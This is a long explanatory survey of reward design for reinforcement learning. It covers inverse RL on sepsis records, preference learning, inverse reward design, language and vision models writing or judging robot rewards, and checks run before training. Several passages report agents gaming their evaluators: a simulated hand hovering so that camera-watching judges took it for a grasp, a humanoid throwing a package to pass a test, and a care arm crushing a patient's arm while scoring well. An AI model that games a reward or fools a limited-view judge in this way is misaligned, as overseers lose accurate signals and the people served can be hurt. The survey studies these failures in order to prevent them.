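| Learned from the records | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
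| All equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Three random sets | 35–46% | 39–54% | 14–24% |

The learned weights were 0.26, 0.06, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.02, compared with about 0.14 each for equal weights. Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors care most about keeping vital signs in range and limiting time on the ventilator. But equal weights matched the doctors almost as well, so the records give little reason to prefer one set to the other. The random sets did much worse, which shows the records rule out some rewards.

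The largest weight is also hard to interpret. The text describes the weighted term as a penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but the printed formula adds that term to the reward. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the result means the opposite of what they concluded.

The near-perfect match on ventilation is less impressive than it looks, because the training admissions averaged about 500 steps and a patient goes on or off the ventilator only a few times. A rule that always left the ventilator as it was would miss one or two changes per admission and still match 99.6 to 99.8 percent of decisions.

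Yu and colleagues also separated "expert" cases, in which doctors intubated the patient once and the trials of breathing without support succeeded. The policy matched 44.5 percent of sedative doses in these cases and 63.4 percent for patients intubated more than once, so the learned reward described care best when treatment had gone badly. The "expert" label is doubtful, because a strong patient can recover quickly under a mediocre doctor.

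### When doctors are neither optimal nor consistent

Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) used hourly data from 33,779 patients to examine whether sepsis records contain the information that such methods need, in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*. In one experiment, they trained models to predict doctors' doses from the patient's condition. The predictions were poor, especially for fluids, which indicates that patients who looked similar in the records often received different doses.

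In the other experiment, Park and colleagues predicted how the severity of the illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Giving the models the actual doses barely improved the predictions, and replacing those doses with other patients' barely worsened them. They suggest that a range of doses may have similar effects on a given patient, but accept that their models may have failed to learn the effects.

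If many doses work about equally well, a doctor's choice among them reflects habit or training more than values. An algorithm that assumes every choice serves a goal will still fit reward weights to those choices. The doctor may also have responded to something at the bedside that nobody recorded.

Some researchers are trying to relax the assumption that the demonstrator is a perfect expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for example, is aimed at imperfect and varied demonstrations. But as Skalse and Abate explain, inferring a reward always requires some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Most methods assume that people are indifferent to risk and discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that both assumptions are often wrong.

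An algorithm that infers a reward from someone's choices can get it wrong if it misjudges their attitude to risk. Suppose a doctor prefers drug A, which always gives 8 healthy days, to drug B, which gives either 20 or none with equal probability. Drug B gives 10 days on average, so a doctor who was indifferent to risk and valued only healthy days would choose it. An algorithm that assumes the doctor is indifferent to risk may therefore infer that the doctor dislikes something else about B. An agent trained on the inferred reward might then avoid B even in patients for whom it reliably gives 20 days.

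Behaviour alone is not enough to learn both the reward and the way people choose. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that some badly wrong explanations always fit the behaviour, even if the algorithm favours simple ones. A nurse who gives a drug late may have wanted to give it on time and failed, or may have wanted the delay. Designers can do better if they have independent evidence about how people choose. In an experimental study by Chan and colleagues, also cited by Skalse and Abate, wrong models of choice caused large errors in the learned reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

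### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In preference learning, people watch two runs of a task and say which is better, and an algorithm looks for a reward that explains their answers. Nobody has to perform the task well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for complex simulated tasks, with people judging less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. In one task, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour. A reward that the researchers had spent two hours writing produced a less elegant backflip.

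The usual model of these judgements is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

G is a run's return under the reward being fitted. If the two runs have equal returns, the probability that A is preferred is one half. The further A's return exceeds the other run's, the closer this probability gets to 1.

Suppose a hospital robot delivers drinks, and its reward subtracts *a* for each minute and *b* for each spill. Ten people compare each pair of deliveries.

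| Delivery | Minutes | Spills | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | −3a |
| B | 2 | 1 | −2a − b |
| C | 3 | 1 | −3a − b |

Six of the ten prefer B to C. Rearranging the formula gives G(B) − G(C) = ln(6/4) ≈ 0.41. The deliveries differ by one minute, so a is 0.41. Eight of the ten prefer A to B, so b − a = ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39 and b is about 1.79. One spill therefore counts as much as 4.4 minutes. The fitted reward also predicts that 86 percent of people would prefer A to C, though nobody has compared that pair. Real systems fit a neural network with many thousands of weights, but they also choose the weights that make the recorded answers as likely as possible.

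The size of the weights depends on how often people disagree. If all ten had preferred A to B, the formula would give an infinite difference in reward, so designers limit the reward's size. This makes it hard to set the penalty for rare disasters. Everyone prefers a safe trip to a crash, but even a hundred such answers do not show whether a crash should outweigh a thousand safe trips or a million.

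Disagreement can also mean that people want different things. If five judges always prefer the faster delivery and five always prefer the one without a spill, the formula scores the two as equally good, although none of the ten thinks so. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) presents a method meant to preserve such differences between users. Its tests used simulated users who had different priorities and made mistakes, so the results don't show how well the method handles disagreements between real people.

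People may not judge by the total reward at all. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare clips of a robot, with each clip's return under the researchers' reward shown above it. In one kind of comparison, most preferred the clip with the lower return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The evidence is thin, but it illustrates an ambiguity in all such data, since the volunteers may have noticed a real fault that the researchers' reward missed, or they may have been swayed by an appearance that didn't matter to the task.

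### Judges who see only part of the outcome

One of the 2017 experiments showed how an agent can exploit a judge's limited view. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it on video. Instead, it learned to hover in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a successful grasp. The judges answered honestly, but they could not see the gap. OpenAI solved that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but designers can fix such a trick only after they discover it.

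Doctors who compare treatments face a similar difficulty, since a chart shows only part of what happened to a patient. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tries to get a fuller picture from discharge summaries, in which doctors describe a patient's stay. The study used 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, used each summary to score the patient's course from 1 to 5.

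| Score | Patient's course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died suddenly or early, perhaps avoidably |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting problems or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

Tan and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by treating a higher-scored stay as preferred to a lower-scored one. They fitted a reward with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in scores and to summaries with more information about sepsis treatment. The reward depends on the patient's measurements and the doses of fluid and vasopressor, so an agent can use it without reading notes.

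Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. Agreement between the language model's scores and theirs was 0.910, where 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement among the clinicians was 0.917. The model therefore scored the summaries much as doctors do. This agreement doesn't measure whether the summaries were accurate or the treatment was good, and some of it is easy to achieve because the scoring scale separates patients who died from those who lived.

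The table below shows how closely different rewards tracked patient outcomes. A value of 1 means that the ranking by reward matches the ranking by outcome, −1 means that the two are exact opposites, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Reward | Days free of organ support | Death in hospital | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
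| SOFA, lactate and survival | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| Learned from shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The learned reward tracked recovery most closely, and the results with shuffled scores confirm that the summaries supplied the information. The figures for discharge destination overstate how well the method works, though, because the language model could read the destination in the summary. The correlation between the survival-only reward and death in hospital would be −1 if both used the same definition of survival. It is not, so the definitions may differ.

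Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward and compared its recommended doses with the doctors'. The further the doctors' doses were from those of the policy trained on summaries, the worse their patients did. Each standard deviation of difference was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, a stronger association than for the other rewards. For mortality, the association was about as strong as for policies trained on rewards that included survival. The same pattern appeared, though more weakly, in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

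These results do not show that following the policy would help. The policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, so many of the doctors who departed from it were probably giving more, as doctors do when a patient gets worse. The analysis adjusted for how ill patients were at the start but not for how their illness developed, and Tan and colleagues describe the results as associations, not effects.

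The scoring scale gives a long, largely irreversible decline a 2 and a sudden death a 1, so the fitted reward favours the slower death. That ranking makes sense for reviewing the quality of care, since the sudden death may have been avoidable, but as a treatment objective it could favour prolonging the life of a patient who cannot recover. The scores also cover the whole hospital stay, while the reward covers at most 72 hours of it. The quality of care on a later ward therefore affects the reward learned for doses given days earlier.

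### Separate questions for a robot arm

It can be hard to judge which of two robot runs is better overall. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a real robot arm moving toast from a tray to a plate. In one run it picks up the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Judges who must choose one overall winner may answer inconsistently, and their choice doesn't record the reason for it.

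Torne and colleagues instead had people compare the runs on individual qualities such as speed, hygiene and care. In the toast task, the judges named the qualities themselves and used 41 different labels. The researchers trained a model to score a run for any named quality, then trained the robot's policy to produce runs with requested scores. They compared this method with imitating the original demonstrations and with learning from overall judgements. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts per method.

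| Task | Imitation only | Overall judgements | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the right bowl | 33% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 34% | 75% |

Overall judgements were barely better than no judgements. The number of answers doesn't explain the gap between overall and separate judgements, because in three of the four tasks the researchers collected about as many of each. In the fourth, which involved shorts, collecting that many overall judgements would have cost too much, so they spent more time collecting overall judgements than separate ones. Separate judgements were nearly twice as quick to collect, since people could answer several questions about each pair of videos.

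The advantage was smaller in one simulated task, rearranging objects, where the success rates were 79 and 84 percent. Separate scores also leave the weighting problem partly unsolved, because somebody still has to decide what scores to request when the robot is in use. Torne and colleagues note that it can be difficult to choose values that the robot's experience covers. For example, a request for maximum speed and maximum care may call for a run unlike any in that experience.

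### Comparing runs that never happened

All these comparisons need runs, including bad ones, which are dangerous to collect from cars or patients. The method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which had mixed results in the tests described earlier, invents the runs instead. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. Together they choose a few measurable quantities, write code to calculate them, and guess the range of each. For a pandemic, the quantities might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.

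An imagined run consists of a random value for each quantity. The algorithm generates many such runs, picks the pair whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far, and presents that pair for comparison. The two runs differ in at most two quantities, to make the choice easier. The answers then determine the weights. When a formula for the true reward supplied the answers, the method needed no more comparisons than methods that learned from real runs, and often fewer.

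Inventing the runs introduces its own errors. As noted earlier, people may struggle to judge impossible runs. The learned reward also gives no weight to any quantity that the language models leave out, however many questions people answer.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 simulated runs from agents trained on the true reward. They did not train a policy on the learned reward, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. A high score on this test is necessary but not sufficient for a good reward, because an agent trained on the learned reward might find behaviour that none of the 500 runs contained, as the traffic agents did when they blocked the on-ramps.

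### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a hand-written reward works well in the situations its designer had in mind, but not necessarily elsewhere. The robot therefore considers every reward that would have worked about as well in those situations, and acts cautiously when these rewards score a new situation differently.

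In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She pictures a map that is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and sets rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot is then sent somewhere that is 5 percent lava, which she never considered.

The method gives each possible set of weights w a probability:

P(w) after seeing the written reward ∝ P(w) before × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

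φ lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the written reward on the original map, and β sets how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done on that map. The original map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is 0 and the weight on lava has no effect on either term. The written reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

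This changes the robot's route. Suppose it has 10 steps and earns 1 point for each step on the target. The direct route takes two steps on dirt and one on lava, leaving seven on the target. The detour takes five steps on dirt, leaving five on the target.

| Possible weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2.8 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| +10 | 17.2 | 5.5 |
| Average | 7.2 | 5.5 |
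| Worst case | −2.8 | 5.5 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a weight of 0 and drives across it. A robot that considers all three possible weights but plans with their average does the same. Uncertainty about the weight changes the route only if the robot also plans for the worst case, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it do.

In their simulations, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the written reward literally. It also avoided lava with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, provided the designer's reward was fitted to those readings. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

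The robot would go round the red squares even if they were gold, because its worst-case estimate would be the same. In medicine, an agent like this might reject every treatment its designer had not considered. Worst-case planning also needs a neutral reference point. Staying still is a reasonable choice for a robot on a lawn, but the medical equivalent could mean leaving a patient in septic shock untreated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by comparing each route with what the robot would usually meet on the original map. The nearest equivalent in medicine would be a comparison with usual care.

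The method also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random and that the written reward works well at least where the designer tested it. Many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote rewards that failed even where they tested them, and their mistakes were far from random, since most of them rated states instead of adding up rewards. The true reward must also be among those the robot considers. If the robot records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no set of weights that penalises lava and nothing else.

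The robot could also ask the designer about what it doesn't know instead of always avoiding it. In a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer repeatedly chooses between two reward functions. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) objects that this assumes the designer already knows every part of the reward and understands its effects. In its method, the user watches the agent's best runs, marks a bad stretch and says what was wrong with it, for example too many lane changes. The algorithm generates similar stretches, trains a network to recognise them, and penalises them in the next round of training.

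In one test of the method, an agent on a grid got +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for each step forward, but turning had no penalty, so it turned on the spot and never moved. Marking four turns in a row as bad was enough to correct this. A program supplied the feedback in all three tests, so they do not show how well people would do at giving it. The method can correct an omission that nobody foresaw, but only after the agent has behaved badly and someone watching has recognised the problem.

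## Letting language and vision models write or judge a robot's reward

Gajcin and colleagues' method needs a person to watch the agent and mark its mistakes, and trial-and-error design needs someone to revise the reward after each round of training. Since 2023, researchers have automated much of this work with language models, which write rewards as short computer programs, and vision models, which evaluate video of the resulting behaviour.

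### Automating trial and error

Most of these systems repeat the same steps, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. A language model receives a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate reward functions. The system checks that the code runs, trains a policy on each candidate and scores the policies. It then gives the language model the best candidate's results, and the model writes a new batch. Human designers already use this kind of trial and error, which some researchers call "graduate student descent", according to the paper.

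*Eureka* (2023) introduced a loop in which GPT-4 writes reward functions as code and revises the best one using training results. In a later run of the method, a language model wrote eight reward functions for making a simulated arm press a button. The policy trained on the best function pressed the button in 89 percent of attempts, while the policy trained on the worst never did. The model was then shown how each part of the best function, such as the rewards for reaching and pressing, had changed during training, and it used this to revise the function.

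The original tests compared Eureka's rewards with rewards written by people. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards did as well or better on every task in one set of simulated robots and on 15 of 20 dexterity tasks. The comparison gives Eureka an advantage, though, because its published version tries 16 candidates in each of five rounds and picks the winner by the same kind of score that later decides the comparison. For each task, there is only one human-written reward, which may have been tuned for another learning algorithm, and Booth and colleagues found that such tuning often fails to carry over. A designer who only needs a working policy may not mind this advantage, since a computer can try 80 rewards more easily than a person can.

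Most of Eureka's rewards resembled the human-written ones only weakly, and further rounds don't seem to bring generated rewards closer to a benchmark's own. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between them, where 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies. Across four methods and ten robot-arm tasks, the distance clearly fell between the first round and the last in one of 40 cases and clearly rose in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not produce better policies. The repeated rounds seem to find rewards that help a particular learner, which is the purpose of shaping, while the score used to select the best reward defines the task.

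### Who supplies the score

In Eureka, the score comes from the benchmark, for example the share of attempts in which the button went down. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, also use a benchmark's score, but they store every reward design in a tree so that the search can return to an earlier one. On hard tasks, nearly all the early designs score close to zero, so the scores barely help the search tell better designs from worse ones. They therefore ask the language model how likely each design is to produce an expert policy, and give its answer less weight as more benchmark scores come in.

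The program that scores a benchmark can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the success tests for 142 simulated tasks and found 61 faults in 49 of them. Forty of the faults passed robots that had not done the task, and the other 21 failed robots that had. One test counted a bell as pressed when the gripper stopped above it. When the researchers required contact, one policy's success rate on that task fell from 95 to 20 percent. Repairing the tests changed up to 9.1 percent of a policy's results but did not change the policies' ranking. Faulty tests could do more damage in a reward search, which would keep any candidate reward whose policy happened to exploit them.

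People can supply the score instead. In the REvolve method, they choose between videos of two policies and write criticisms for the language model. Their judgments cover qualities that no benchmark measures, but someone has to watch videos in every round.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 to judge behavior from video. Their system splits an instruction into stages, scores each one between 0 and 1, and describes what went wrong. In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package, and this passed the benchmark's test because the package reached the target. An early policy from the new system leaned on the package with the robot's torso. GPT-5 detected this and rewrote the reward. The new version multiplied the points for moving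 the package by the amount of contact from whichever hand touched it less, so the robot earned nothing for progress unless it pushed with both hands.

The table compares the two systems with the benchmarks' own hand-written dense rewards.

| Reward written by | Tabletop tasks: success | Tabletop tasks: followed instructions | Humanoid tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: followed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
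| People | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

Watching the video made most of the difference. When the researchers added this step to a version of Eureka, the score for following instructions rose from 0.35 to 0.82. But GPT-4.1 gave that score, also after watching videos. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 overlook the same faults, the score can rise even if those faults remain. A thrown package is easy to see, so the improvement on that task is probably real.

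In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) used a video model to criticise how simulated robots moved, and also tried a trotting policy on a real four-legged robot. People preferred the results to those of other methods in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, a modest advantage. The trotting results also show how little a video score can reveal. The researchers measured each gait from the simulator's data, multiplying scores for staying up, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly.

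| Method | Video model's score (out of 5) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The video model gave almost the same score to policies with accuracies of 10 and 80 percent. Accuracy is calculated as a product, so a robot that trotted neatly at the wrong speed would have an accuracy close to zero, and speed is hard to judge from a video.

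### Six methods on equal terms

Each of these papers tested its own method in its own way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested six methods on one benchmark, BIRD: Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, the Reward Design Agent, R* and CARD. The 21 tasks came from four simulated suites. MuJoCo has simple bodies that run, hop or swim, Meta-World has a robot arm at a table, Assistax has an arm that cares for a person, and HumanoidBench has humanoids. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search for a reward trained 40 policies, except that CARD trained four per search and ran only on MuJoCo and Meta-World.

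REvolve, which here used benchmark scores instead of human choices, did best overall and fell behind the Reward Design Agent only on HumanoidBench. CARD did worst, though by less than its much smaller amount of training would suggest, and none of the remaining methods consistently beat another. Later rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights on the reward's terms and seldom changed its structure.

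The researchers then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, using up to three of the methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that had earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work

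With 30 comparisons at the usual 95 percent confidence level, about one choice would look clearly helpful by luck, so even this short list may include a choice that doesn't help. Many of the choices that failed were the researchers' own ideas, and others came from published methods whose designers had presumably found them useful on other tasks.

The researchers started from the Reward Design Agent, tried 24 configurations, and arrived at a system that combines simple choices and uses a vision model to rank the candidates. They also made a version that differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success test. Over all 21 tasks, that version came first and the vision-ranked one second, both ahead of all six published methods. A vision model can therefore replace the benchmark's score with a fairly small loss in performance, at least when the benchmark also judges the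 result.

### What people saw in the high-scoring policies

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 clips without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated how fully the robot had done the task. The table shows the ratings and benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and how closely the two agree in ranking the clips.

| Suite | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
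|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The study is small, and the uncertainty for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76, but the averages suggest that the two weak correlations have opposite causes. In the care tasks, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose. They were probably mistaken about many of these clips, since the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. People rated the humanoids lower than the benchmark did because they could see that the robot was not really walking or crawling, which the benchmark got wrong.

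In the worst case, from an Assistax task in which a robot arm scratches an itch, a policy earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward, which is calculated with the benchmark's own reward function. But at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. That is enough to cause severe pain, according to the paper, which cites an international standard for robots that work near people.

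A video of a tool resting on an arm would look much the same at 3 newtons of force as at 3,000. A short spike in force is even harder to catch because vision models sample only some of the frames. In these experiments, the model received 20 frames from each 1,000-step run, or one every 50 steps. More frames would not have solved the problem, since force is invisible and a simulated patient may not flinch or bruise.

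The simulator recorded the force, and the reference reward includes terms for contact force, but the policy still scored well. A total over 1,000 steps can easily hide a brief injury. The policy did badly on another Assistax reward, which represents the patient's preferences, so checking that score would have given a warning. The researchers recommend giving vision models the measurements that matter for each task, such as speed. That would help here only if someone had first recognised that force mattered. A hard limit on force would be safer than relying on any judge.

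Of 67 clips of learned humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the robots flailed wildly. To check whether this was just an accident of training, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies. A better reward-writing system would not fix this, because it would still be optimising for a reference reward that scores such behaviour too highly.

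Unnatural movement is sometimes harmless, and people don't always agree on what looks natural. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. A factory might accept an ugly gait that worked. The way a care robot moves matters more to the person it touches, but task descriptions usually leave this out.

In these experiments, the vision model judged poor policies about as accurately as the human raters did, but it was less accurate on good ones. For high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for people. Its ratings would therefore be least reliable when a search used them to choose between the best candidates. The model also scored some clips that did not show the outcome, which nobody noticed until people looked at the clips.

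### Judging success on a real robot

Exact object positions are generally available only in a simulator, so a robot learning in a real kitchen needs a person to score each attempt or a model to score it from camera images. Some models only classify an attempt as a success or failure, while others estimate progress throughout it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 ways of judging robots and found that the easier a judgement is to obtain and the more often it is made, the less you can infer about the task from a high score.

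Which errors are acceptable in a model's judgments depends on how the judgments are used. A judge used to rank finished policies needs to be right on average, because the policies did not train against it. A judge that supplies the reward must have no weakness that a policy could find, because training is a search for high scores and one weakness may be enough to get them.

Current detectors fall well short of that. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures labelled correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks where success depended on whether parts were properly in contact, none scored above 0.60. Detectors built for robot failures did worse than all but the smallest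 general-purpose models. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to label the attempt a success, and longer reasoning did not correct this.

A detector that scores 0.77 can still give most of its rewards to failures, because a robot that is still learning fails most of the time. Suppose the robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and the detector is right about 77 percent of both successes and failures. It will reward about 8 of the 10 successes and 21 of the 90 failures, so nearly three quarters of the rewards will go to failures. If the errors were random, the robot could still learn, because each success would be more likely to be rewarded than each failure. But if the detector always mistakes the same kind of failure for success, the robot will learn to repeat that failure.

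In a simulated assembly task described in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision model supplied the only reward and often reported success before the robot had finished. The reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task. Similar errors can spread without reinforcement learning. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that robots often learn by imitating recorded attempts that an automatic check has labelled successful, so a failure that passes the check becomes an example to copy.

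Imperfect detectors can still be useful. *RoboReward* (2026) trained reward models on recordings of many real robots. A real robot learned better with rewards from the larger model than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though not as well as with rewards from people. The larger RoboReward model scored only 0.62 in the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, so a detector's accuracy across many robots is not enough to tell whether it will help on a particular task.

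The safest way to check whether a model's reward tracks success is to measure success separately. *SOLE-R1* (2026) did this for robots whose only reward came from a model that watched video. Neither the learner nor the reward model had access to the signals used to judge success. The measure was still generous, because it counted an attempt as successful if the robot met the condition at any moment, such as by briefly lifting an object and then dropping it.

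### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A reward can also be bad even when the robot's success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer that scores video frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened another drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they instead trained the arm on the simulator's own measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

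Robometer had looked reliable beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But most of the failures achieved very little, which made them easy to spot. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

The reason wrong-drawer failures increased lies in how training changes the mix of outcomes. Suppose training maximises reward but penalises distance from the original policy, with a strength β. The best policy then makes each attempt more or less common according to

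new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

If the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Both therefore became more common, at the expense of attempts that did nothing, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher. With an illustrative β of 0.5 and every attempt given its group's average reward, the formula predicts that successes will rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent. The actual results were 27 and 25 percent.

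The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real arm. The table gives the results of 120 trials for each reward.

| Training in simulation | Opened the middle drawer | Failed by opening another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

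The last row shows a repair. After each simulated attempt, the system returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, redrew the scene and had Robometer score the new images. In those images, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. This method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, so it would not work for a robot that learns entirely in a real kitchen.

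The same reasoning gives the designer a test to run before training. A person or a simulator labels a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy, and the designer checks whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. In nine studies, the test correctly predicted whether training would make these failures more common, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions in advance. The test takes far fewer labels than labelling all 5,040 attempts in a full training run. But someone still has to think of the wrong drawer as a separate kind of failure. In the scratching task, the equivalent would have been to label attempts by how hard the arm pressed.

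## Testing a reward function and limiting the harm it can do

The test for wrong-drawer failures needs a few hundred labelled attempts, but a designer can find some faults even earlier, with arithmetic alone.

### Before training

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses a driving reward with only three values. A trip that reaches its destination has a return of 10, a parked car has 0 and a crash has −50.

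The designer should first compare the reward with a list of everything that matters on a drive. This reward gives a smooth, legal trip the same score as one that terrifies the passenger and runs three red lights. The designer should also look for terms that describe how to drive instead of what the driving should achieve. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed had such terms. One such term penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

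The second step is to imagine pairs of runs that everyone would rank the same way and check that the better run has the higher return. The example passes on the easy pairs, since arriving has a higher return than parking, and parking has a higher return than crashing. A harder pair compares the parked car with one that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth. The second car's average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the parked car's, though most people would rather leave it parked.

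Next, the designer calculates the accepted risk by finding the point where two options score equally, as in the earlier driving examples. Driving and parking score equally when the chance of a crash is one in six, so driving scores higher than parking for any car that crashes less often than that.

The last step before training is to vary the weights. A parked car scores 0 in every row of this table.

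| Return for a crash | Average return, crashing on 1 trip in 10 | Average return, crashing on 1 trip in 100 | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 9.4 | 1 in 6 |
| −100 | −1 | 8.9 | 1 in 11 |
| −1,000 | −91 | −0.1 | 1 in 101 |

Changing the crash value to −100 corrects the ranking of the first car, but the second still scores as acceptable. A reward can therefore give the right result in every comparison the designer thought of and still be wrong in others. For medical rewards with many weights, a designer could rescore recorded hospital stays under each plausible set of weights and see which rankings change. Zhao asks researchers to report the range of settings in which a policy remains acceptable, as well as the setting in which it outperforms the alternatives.

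### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns the comparison of runs into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs, the reward function ranks the same runs by their returns, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and Y is the number that only the person does. The coefficient is based on Kendall's tau and, like it, ranges from −1 to 1. Here is the coefficient for the driving example, where the second "run" is a mixture of two runs.

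| Run | Return | Reward's ranking | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1st | 1st |
| Arrives 9 times in 10, otherwise crashes | 4 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3rd | 2nd |
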